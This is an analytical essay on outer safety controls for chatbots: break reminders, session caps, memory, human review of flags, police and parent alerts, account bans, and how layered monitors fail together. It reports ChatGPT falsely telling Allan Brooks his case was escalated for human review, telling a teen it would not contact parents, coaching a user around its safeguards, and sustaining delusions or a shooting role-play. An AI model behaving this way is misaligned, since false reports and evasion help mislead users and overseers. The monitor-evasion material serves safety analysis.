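On 7 October 2026 OpenAI gave an update on the teen version in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. According to company figures from that day, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared.

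This doesn't show that the reminders caused anyone to stop, because some of these chats would have ended in the next five minutes anyway. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to subtract the share of similar chats that end or pause without a reminder.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that chats which have lasted long enough to trigger a reminder end at a steady rate, with an average of m minutes left. Without any reminder, the share ending within five minutes would be

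1 − e^(−5/m).

If the average is 8 minutes, 46% of the chats end in that time, and the reminder may have had no effect. If it is 30 minutes, only 15% do, and the reminder may account for about 30 percentage points. Real chats won't follow this formula exactly, but OpenAI's figure is compatible with both cases. Counting breaks as well as endings makes the reminder's effect even harder to measure, because people also pause to eat or answer the door.

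OpenAI could answer the question by randomly choosing which teenagers see a reminder when one is due, then comparing how many stop. It should also compare their total use over the following days, since someone who ends one chat may open another ten minutes later. In more than half of the conversations, the teenager carried on for at least five minutes. People who are strongly attached to a chatbot may be the most likely to press "Keep chatting", and the average effect could hide how reminders affect this group, which matters most.

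The other figures from October suggest whom a time limit would affect. According to The Straits Times, teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours straight. The average could be low even if some teenagers were heavy users, since 2% of them chatting for three hours every day would add only 3.6 minutes to it.

According to Mint, OpenAI also reported that more than 80% of sessions over three hours included at least one prompt related to learning. A three-hour limit would therefore interrupt some homework. But a session counts even if the teenager asked one algebra question and spent the rest of it confiding in the chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how much of this long use was study.

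### Reminders, fresh chats and hard caps

Bing had a session cap, which forced the user to start a new chat, and a daily cap, which blocked further chats until the allowance renewed. A break reminder is weaker than either because the user can dismiss it and continue with the same context.

If a reminder had appeared before turn 59 of the invented chat, the man could have dismissed it and sent his question about the car. The model would have read the same 59 messages, presumably without the reminder. A reminder might still have helped at turn 51, when he mentioned that he had not slept for four days. Reminders work best for people who have lost track of time and would stop if they noticed.

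The effect of forcing a new chat depends on where the break falls, because the model no longer reads what came before it. Bing's limit of ten exchanges would have split the man's conversation into three chats of 20 messages each. The second would have contained his threat against the supervisor, his request for the address and the model's refusal. The third would have started at turn 41 with an apparently innocent question about a character in a short story, and would have included both the scene from turn 42 and the request at turn 59. The model would have read that last request without some of the best evidence of danger, but with the text that made the request easier to accept.

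Bing's original limit of five exchanges would have done better in this case. The last chat would have begun at turn 51, without the scene. The man would have had to ask openly for details about tampering with a car, or paste the scene in, and the model would have had fewer concessions to build on. But the limit would also have split his harmless work on the letter across two chats, forcing him to explain his complaint again halfway through.

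The effect of a fresh chat also depends on the model. It should help a model like GPT-4o, which became less reliable during the long test by Nicholls and colleagues. But it could make GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 less careful, because it would remove the history that seems to have made them cautious. *DelusionEval* suggests that removing old messages helps on average, but models with less history still often failed to discourage self-harm.

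A hard cap is the only one of the three that limits total use. It is useful against harm that builds up over months of nightly conversations and may not be visible in any single chat. It works poorly against dangerous requests, because someone can get instructions in a few messages. The man's chat had 30 exchanges, so he could have finished it within even Bing's first daily allowance of 50. A hard cap may also cut someone off just after they mention suicide, and users can still turn to another company's chatbot.

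Quiet Hours have an advantage over a cap that the provider sets for everyone because parents can choose the hours to suit their child. A parent who knows that a child stays up talking to ChatGPT can block it at night and leave the afternoon free for homework. The parent still has to notice the problem and link the accounts.

### How memory can undo a fresh start

Clearing the context worked for Microsoft's purpose because the next session began without the old messages. Many chat apps now have a memory feature that saves notes about the user, or searches earlier conversations for relevant passages, and adds this material to the context of a new chat, even though the user sees an empty screen.

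The effect depends on what the app carries over. Suppose it saves a note that the man's supervisor ruined his life. The model agreed with this claim at turn 52 to comfort him, but in the next chat it would look like an established fact. A note that a user thinks of the chatbot as his partner could let the relationship resume at the first message, even if a cap had ended the previous chat an hour earlier. A few notes should have less influence than hundreds of old messages, though *DelusionEval* tested real histories, not notes of this kind.

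Memory can also preserve evidence that a fresh chat would otherwise lose. OpenAI's safety summaries of earlier warning signs are designed to do this. After a forced break, a provider could carry only such warnings into the next chat and leave out ordinary memory. That would keep the model from resuming the old relationship or grievance while still alerting it to the danger. However, harmless users would have to repeat their preferences and the background to their work.

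OpenAI lets parents turn off memory and chat history on a linked teenager's account, controls it announced in *Building towards age prediction*. But a user can still continue an old conversation by pasting it into a new chat, where the model will read it as part of the context.

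## From a flag to a human decision or an account ban

Software can halt a reply, switch models or count messages without anyone reading the conversation. But a human reviewer usually has to decide whether a user is about to hurt someone, and the provider has to get the right conversation to that reviewer in time.

Suppose a monitor for violence flags the invented chat at turn 59, when the man asks how to tamper with a car. The provider could only store the flag, or it could queue the chat for an employee to read. The employee could then close the case, ban the account or call the police. If the man were a teenager whose parents had linked their account to his, the provider could also alert them.

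### How a flag reaches a reviewer

OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, together with human review. The company reports any attempt to upload child sexual abuse material, but leaves more to judgement in cases of violence. Reviewers can involve the police if they believe there is an immediate danger, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

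Human review is hard to scale. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimate that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. In a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.5 million people. Spending ten minutes on each of them would require 6,250 reviewers working 40 hours a week, without counting the users who show signs of psychosis or mania.

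A provider therefore has to choose which flags people read. If 1,000 flags arrive each day and the team can read 900, then 3,000 will be waiting after a month. Reading them in order of arrival would delay an urgent case by more than three days, so the provider needs to rank the most dangerous cases first. A classifier usually does this ranking too, and a case it ranks too low may wait a long time.

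Reviewers also make mistakes. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that its systems flagged her former partner's account over "mass casualty weapons" and that the company suspended it, then restored it after a human review, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. She says she sent the company evidence of his harassment in November 2025, and that it called the situation "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges including communicating bomb threats.

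These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the monitor worked and a human reviewer reversed the result. The reviewer may have considered only whether the man was planning to use such weapons. The woman's report included evidence from outside the chats and should have changed how the company interpreted the earlier flag.

### Allan Brooks's million-word conversation

Reviewers only see flags for the kinds of harm that the provider looks for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

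In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe through his conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversations ran to more than a million words over about 300 hours. He stopped believing this after around three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

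Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, obtained the full logs with Brooks's permission. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened, it said it was escalating the conversation for review. Hours later it said that several critical flags had been submitted and the case was awaiting human review as a serious incident. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, explains that none of this was true. ChatGPT could not request a human review or see whether an automatic monitor had flagged anything. OpenAI confirmed both points to him.

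Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. He received an automated screening message, then a reply from the team explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored. He asked for the case to go to the trust and safety or legal team, and received a general message about chatbots making things up. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, was also unsuccessful.

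Adler also ran OpenAI classifiers on the logs, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. He told Nolan that the company had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT "over-validating" Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

Adler's test shows that the technology to notice the problem existed. It does not show what OpenAI's live systems detected in May 2025, because Adler ran the classifiers on the transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had built these classifiers for emotional cues to study how people use ChatGPT, and a research tool does not necessarily run on live chats or send anything to a reviewer. To use them as an alarm, OpenAI would also have needed to know how often they flag ordinary friendly chats, since a classifier that flags every warm reply would fill the review queue with such chats.

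The flags were also on ChatGPT's messages, not on anything Brooks had done wrong, so a ban would have made little sense. It would have been more useful to interrupt the chat, change the model's instructions, or have someone contact him.

To address these failures, Adler wants providers to give a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and test whether it describes them honestly. He also recommends that they staff support teams properly, use the safety classifiers they already have, and nudge people out of very long chats into new ones. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* also includes his suggestion to make the chatbot slower to ask follow-up questions.

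Being honest about features would take little effort, and it matters because a user who wrongly believes that a conversation has been reported may not report it themselves. Brooks was sceptical enough to write to the company himself, but someone who believed ChatGPT's account would have waited for a review that was not going to happen. OpenAI told Nolan that these conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its responses to people in distress.

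### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations, and about a dozen employees reviewed them. Some thought the messages suggested a real threat and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard for doing so.

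OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. A spokeswoman later said a report would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Financial Express.

DW reports that on 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, before taking her own life. At least 25 other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government says that OpenAI's staff had a prearranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention the account.

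The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT either. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that she had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, writes that she continued to use ChatGPT through "various accounts". *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that a journalist who later revealed some of her conversations found that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its safeguards.

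Accounts differ on who decided not to alert the police. Financial Express attributes the decision to OpenAI's leadership. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert them. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Who made the decision matters for any reform, because better criteria for reviewers would achieve little if another department could overrule them for other reasons.

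Nearly eight months passed between the flag and the killings. OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent in June, which suggests that requiring imminent danger was part of the problem, because such a rule will miss people who become violent slowly. The NYU proposal to refer only credible, specific and imminent threats might have led to the same decision.

The police also had information that OpenAI's reviewers presumably lacked. Officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms. But they had not seen the violent scenes that the reviewers had, and either piece of information might have looked less alarming alone than the two together. A report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since the earlier visits had not, but it would have let someone with both pieces of information decide what to do.

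OpenAI changed its rules after the shooting. Canadian ministers met company representatives in Ottawa in late February and called the meeting disappointing. Two days later, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, OpenAI said it would report the same account to the police if it found it now. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

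A promise about this one account is weak evidence of how the new rule works, because the company already knew how the case had ended. A better test would be to count the other accounts from June 2025 that the company would report to the police under the rule, and to have reviewers judge those cases without knowing how they ended.

### How certain to be before calling the police

The disagreement inside OpenAI went beyond one account. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* relays a later Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources familiar with the matter. They described a summer 2025 meeting where staff from several departments discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria for police referrals. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, while the legal team argued for greater user privacy.

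According to the same sources, the company had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a photograph of himself with a gun and a map of his school. ChatGPT reportedly continued the role-play for hours. The employees did not know of any violence he had committed since.

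The Texas teenager apparently hurt nobody, but one harmless outcome is weak evidence that both decisions were right. If one in 20 such teenagers went on to attack a school, never intervening would be a terrible policy, even though 19 out of 20 cases would end harmlessly.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides may have been disagreeing about. Let p be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, b the harm an attack would do, and q the chance that a police report would prevent it. Let c be the harm done by a police visit to someone who would never have attacked. A report does more good than harm on average when

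p > c / (qb + c).

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary police visit and a report would prevent one attack in ten, the company should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 reports would concern people who were never going to attack anyone. Two reviewers could agree on how dangerous a user was and still disagree about calling the police, because they differ on how bad an attack or an unnecessary visit would be, or on how likely a report is to prevent an attack.

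OpenAI has pointed to the harms of an unnecessary police visit, including the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. The harm can be much greater for someone in a mental health crisis. Nolan describes the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. In April 2025 he told the chatbot that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. His father called the police that day after an altercation, hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

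OpenAI did not make that call, but a reviewer who read Taylor's messages would have faced the same choice as his father, from much further away and with less knowledge of him. A provider that can contact only the police has poor options. It would do better if it could contact a mental health crisis team, where one exists.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts from OpenAI about what it calls high-risk situations. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders when it launched its teen version in August 2026. A parent may know things about a child that no reviewer could learn from a chat, and can respond without involving the police.

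*ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that the alerts failed in most tests. Testers played four invented teenagers in crisis, aged 13 to 17, on more than a dozen new accounts. They linked each account to a parent's before sending the first message. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but none led to an alert.

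In a separate set of tests, the institute ran hundreds of mental health prompts on two accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for crisis resources. The only four alerts came from these two accounts.

| Accounts | Use | Alerts | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen new accounts, free tier | Conversations of up to one hour | 0 | None arrived |
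| One account, before the teen version launched | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of them calling for crisis resources | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| A different account, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of them calling for crisis resources | 2 | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

OpenAI objects that most of the testing may have taken place before its parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*. The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and has since added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

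The objection could explain some of the missing alerts. Common Sense Media doesn't say how many accounts were on each side of the three-hour line, or whether the disclosures on the older links came after the three hours had passed. But a delay that long is itself a weakness. A parent who links the accounts one evening because a child seems to be in danger would get no alerts for the first few hours, and might not have known about the delay until OpenAI updated its help page.

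The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. Its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence that alerts often fail. The new accounts were on the free tier, while the account that produced the later alerts was paid, so they differed in more than their history. One of those alerts also came from a test on 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, so an account may not need weeks of sensitive conversations to trigger an alert, unless testers had already been using that account. Running the same script on new and old accounts of the same tier, all linked for at least a day, would help settle the question.

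The objection about linking does not seem to explain the three-day delay on an account that testers used for weeks. A queue for human review could explain it, although other causes are possible. Later alerts came faster, but OpenAI sent no more as the testers continued to discuss the same subjects. The emails also didn't give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell from them how recent the danger was or whether it was still growing.

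The assessment also contains a screenshot in which ChatGPT tells a 16-year-old that it won't contact parents, although alerts were switched on. This is the reverse of what happened to Brooks, who was told of a report that didn't exist. The false assurance might encourage a teenager to talk, but one who later learned of an alert would have good reason to feel betrayed.

One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the missing alert on her accounts as a failure, as it did for the others, but an email to her father might have put her in more danger. A school counsellor or a crisis service would have been a safer contact, but a system that can notify only the linked parent cannot alert either one.

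Most teenagers may never be covered by the alerts, because linking is the teenager's choice and they can unlink at any time. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that parental controls on social media do little for most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. Some of those parents might then watch their child less closely.

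Common Sense Media receives part of the institute's funding from industry, including the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings.

An adult could similarly name a trusted contact in advance, whom the provider may notify in a crisis. This avoids much of the privacy problem, because the user chooses the person and agrees to the contact while well. It would help the most isolated users least. The man in the invented chat says at turn 51 that the chatbot is the only one on his side, so he may have nobody to name. If he had named someone years earlier, the provider would have to make sure that this person was not the one he was now angry with.

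### What a ban leaves undone

A provider can ban an account without deciding whether to involve an outsider, which may be part of a ban's appeal. The ban stops the person from getting the provider's help through that account. In June 2025, a ban also let OpenAI take some action while its staff disagreed about taking more.

A banned user can open another account, as happened in the Tumbler Ridge case. The new account starts with an empty record, so any monitor that relies on earlier warning signs has to collect them again. The user also now knows which messages led to the ban. The ban may therefore weaken the provider's monitoring by moving a dangerous user to an account it isn't watching.

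To stop banned users from returning with a new account, a provider could look for signs that two accounts belong to the same person, such as a shared payment card, phone number or device. People who want to avoid detection can change most of these. Family members may also share a device, so a strict match could ban a user's relatives. Checking identity documents would make bans harder to evade, but all users would have to provide them.

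The user can also move to another company's chatbot or run an open-weight model at home. The first provider can then no longer see the conversation, and any new provider doesn't know about the ban.

Bans may work better against organised misuse than against a person planning violence alone, who needs only one working account. Organised groups can also open new accounts, but losing many at once disrupts their work, and the provider can publish what it learned about their methods. OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began publishing reports on them in February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. These included a suspected crime group in Cambodia and a Russian influence operation.

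Instead of banning the user, a provider can leave the account open, limit its capabilities and review it more closely. This keeps the warning signs in one place and gives the provider more chances to notice if the danger becomes urgent. But the provider also continues to serve someone it believes may be dangerous, and the approach works only if the model stops helping and a person keeps reviewing the conversations. The Texas teenager's account, as the unnamed sources describe it, shows that this approach can fail badly when the model goes along with the user.

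A ban without a report can leave a dangerous person with no one watching, so a provider that bans someone for apparent plans of violence should decide at the same time who else needs to know. Not every such ban should lead to a police visit. When the provider chooses not to report, it could record why and reconsider if the same person returns on a new account.

### The privacy cost of human review

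People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, often because they don't want to tell another person. A reviewer who opens the man's chat at turn 59 will also read about his dismissal, his benefits and his sleeplessness. If the flag is a false alarm, an employee has read all of this for nothing, and the man will probably never find out.

OpenAI monitors users' chats for safety even if they opt out of having those chats train future models, according to *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (Çıtak, 2025). Someone who opts out could easily assume that nobody will read the conversation.

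Showing reviewers less text would protect privacy but make their decisions worse. The man's question about the car could come from a novelist, and a reviewer who saw only turns 57 to 60 might well close the case. The threat at turn 21 and the request for an address at turn 27 change the meaning of that question. A provider could start with a short automatic summary, without the user's name, and show reviewers the full conversation only if the summary suggests a serious threat. Reviewers would read fewer harmless chats in full, but the summary could leave out a crucial message.

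More reporting could also change what people write. Someone who expects a chatbot to call the police may stop mentioning violent thoughts, including thoughts they would never act on and might have got help with. It is unknown how often this would happen, but it would make a low threshold less useful, because the provider would lose some of the warnings it had lowered the threshold to catch.

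## The argument for controls beyond the model's refusals

Outer controls cost money, process private messages and interrupt some people who have done nothing wrong. The argument for having them anyway has four premises:

1. Some conversations will lead to serious harm unless something stops them.
2. The model fails to stop some of these conversations.
3. An outer control would stop some of the conversations that the model fails to stop.
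4. Those extra stops prevent more harm than the control causes through false alarms, lost privacy and expense.

If all four are true, the provider should run the control as well as train the model to refuse. The first two have good support, since many models refuse less reliably in long chats and some users have come to serious harm. The third depends on whether the control makes the same mistakes as the model. The fourth depends on how rare dangerous conversations are and on what the provider does when the control flags one.

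### What a monitor adds to the model's refusals

A dangerous conversation continues only if the model and the outer control both fail. The chance of this is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(outer control fails, given that the model failed).

Suppose the model fails to stop 200 of 1,000 dangerous conversations. If a monitor misses 10% of those, 20 get past both. If it misses half, 100 do.

A monitor's published miss rate usually covers harmful content in general, not just the conversations that a particular model failed to stop. For example, a model might fail to stop 200 of 1,000 harmful conversations, while a monitor misses 100 of the same 1,000, or 10%. If the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, both will fail on about 20 conversations. If the same conversations are difficult for both, they could both fail on as many as 100, even though the monitor's miss rate is still 10%.

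Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for the cases in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, then

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the model fails to stop 20% of harmful conversations and the monitor misses 10%, both fail on 20 conversations in 1,000 when their failures are uncorrelated, and on 60 when the correlation is one third. The highest correlation possible with these rates is about 0.67, at which both fail on 100. Even then, the monitor stops half of the 200 conversations that the model lets through. Correlation reduces the benefit of another safeguard, but the benefit disappears only if the safeguard catches nothing that the model misses.

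### Layered barriers in medicine and engineering

Engineers call this approach defence in depth. It uses several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), the technologies that rely on it, such as nuclear reactors, tend to be complex, face uncertain threats and have serious consequences when they fail.

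Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the protection gained by combining safeguards depends on how independently they fail. A single safeguard that fails 1% of the time lets through one danger in 100. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time let through only one in 10 billion if they fail independently, but one in ten if they always fail together.

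OpenAI and Google DeepMind both cite defence in depth when describing their safety work. Dung and Mai examined ways of training models, not monitors, and tentatively concluded that the easiest methods to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. If so, a provider may gain more from a different kind of safeguard than from more training of a similar kind.

The psychologist James Reason compared safety barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page on an American patient-safety site, warns that the holes may not be independent. Before an operation, staff label the X-rays, and the surgeon meets the patient and signs the correct side of the body. An emergency can weaken several of these checks at once, because a hurried technologist may mislabel the X-ray and the surgeon may first see the patient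 unconscious in the operating room.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, treats such a common cause separately. Let c be the chance that one cause defeats both barriers, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each fails for its own reasons when that cause is absent. Then

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c)q₁q₂.

If two barriers each fail independently 1% of the time, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. A common cause that makes both fail once in 1,000 cases raises this to about 11 in 10,000. Reducing either barrier's independent failures would then help very little. In a chat, a common cause might be a language that was rare in the training data of both the model and the monitor.

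Reason's model fits some dangerous conversations badly. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that it emphasises chance over deliberate action, whereas a user who wants forbidden help can keep trying until something works. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting past both the AI model and the monitor, the user would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 64% chance in 50. This is a reason to use controls that close the chat or restrict the account.

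### Why a monitor may repeat the model's mistakes

Models learn from much of the same text, so a model used as a monitor may misjudge the same cases as the model it monitors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers. A provider that buys its monitor from another company may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

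These results are indirect evidence because they show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. But a surprising event would push even independent forecasters' errors in the same direction.

Training data can also cause a monitor to miss a specific kind of harmful reply. Developers often use safety-trained models to write the harmless examples for a monitor, and those models tend to refuse harmful requests. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that, in two training sets, when a reply to a harmful request contained refusal wording, it was almost always labelled "harmless". A monitor can learn to rely on that wording and pass a partial refusal, in which the model apologises but then gives the instructions.

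Sharing a base model with the monitor is less of a weakness if the model detects the danger but answers anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined harmful requests that models still answered after the researchers had tried to strengthen their refusals. The researchers' classifier had labelled most of these requests harmless for Gemma but harmful for Qwen. A monitor with a similar ability to detect harm could catch many of Qwen's failures but would probably miss most of Gemma's. The models described earlier that detected a user's distress but offered no help had a problem like Qwen's.

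The context can also mislead both the model and the monitor. In the invented chat, a monitor that reads the whole conversation sees the request for a short story at turn 41, so it might accept the later questions about the car as a writer's research, as the model did. A monitor that reads only turn 59 avoids this influence but misses the threat at turn 21.

Other differences between the monitor and the model should make their mistakes less alike. A monitor doesn't answer the user, so its developers have no reason to train it to be agreeable. It can also use information the model never receives, such as earlier flags on the account. Some controls, such as a limit on the number of turns in a conversation, don't judge language at all, so their failures have little to do with the model's. But a turn limit also stops long, harmless conversations, so a control needs more than independence from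 the model to be useful.

### Tests of whether safeguards fail together

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured shared failures directly, though with AI agents instead of chats. The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a safeguard should block. The safeguards included language models acting as judges and a list of 174 rules that matched patterns in the action's text.

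Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their mistakes were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Each judge therefore missed about half of the actions that the other missed, as in the pessimistic example above. The list of rules missed slightly more, 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

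A safeguard's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules cut the list's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, yet under the stricter way of counting, it caught two or three that each group of judges had missed. A provider choosing a monitor should therefore test it on conversations that the provider's model has failed to stop.

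Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and the rules missed 52.9% of an unfamiliar set of actions. The result may also transfer poorly to conversations. A rule can match the text of a command that deletes a database, but a chatbot may gradually confirm someone's delusion without ever using a phrase that a rule could match.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards around a small open-weight model. A separate guard model provided most of the protection, reducing the attacks' success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. The guard model let through 19% of another kind of attack, so its effectiveness depended on the type of attack.

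Pairs of safeguards often failed on the same harmful requests, but the results of two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model overlapped about as much. Much of the overlap between safeguards came from some requests being easier to get answered than others. Yang similarly attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' shared failures to difficult cases, depending on the method. Building a monitor differently may not help much with cases that are hard for any monitor.

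*CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, is too optimistic about how independently its safeguards would fail. It argues that its seven layers overlap little because they come from five fields, including aviation safety and cryptography. It acknowledges that the layers that interpret meaning may fail together, but it estimates the effect with a formula instead of measuring it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an older experiment that gives reason for caution. Knight and Leveson found that programs people had written independently from the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

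### ChatGPT's app compared with its API

ChatGPT's app may have safety filters and other controls that its API lacks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations, each with 20 user messages and 20 replies. The researchers tested both services as OpenAI supplied them, without adding a monitor of their own.

Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user. The researchers used 14 opening messages, mostly about conspiracy theories or experiences that suggested mania or psychosis, and tried each with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both routes. For the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

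Two assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and protective ones, such as pushing back. They scored each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The table shows the average total scores per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and route | All harmful behaviours | All protective behaviours | Referral to help |
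|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| GPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.37) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) | 1.50 (0.44) |
| GPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) | 0.85 (0.27) |

GPT-4o did much better in the app, while GPT-5 did somewhat worse. The difference in GPT-5's harmful behaviour is smaller than either standard error, so it could easily be chance. The difference in its protective behaviour, which scored lower in the app, is larger but still uncertain with only 14 conversations in each group.

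The GPT-4o result is consistent with outer controls protecting the app's users, but the study cannot isolate their effect. The app and the API may also differ in their system prompts, tools or fine-tuning, and the app may pass sensitive messages to another model. OpenAI can change a model without notice. In an August 2025 test through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour, but by October it showed more protective than harmful behaviour. A change that large could hide a monitor's effect or be mistaken for it.

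Whatever made GPT-4o safer in the app also seems to have worked less well as conversations went on. After about 15 exchanges, the model reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation about as much as it did through the API. OpenAI could measure what a monitor contributes by running the same model with the same instructions, with and without the monitor.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose that 100 chats in every million are harmful, and that a monitor detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the rest. It correctly stops 90 chats and wrongly stops about 1,000. The share of its stops that are correct is

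90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

The monitor is wrong about only one harmless chat in 1,000, yet about 11 of every 12 chats it stops are harmless.

The benefit is also smaller than 90 chats, because the model would have refused in many of them anyway. If the model fails in 20 of the 100 harmful chats, the monitor catches 18 of them when its mistakes are independent of the model's. If all ten of the monitor's misses are among those 20, it catches only ten. The provider therefore stops between 56 and 100 harmless chats for each harmful chat it stops that the model would have let continue.

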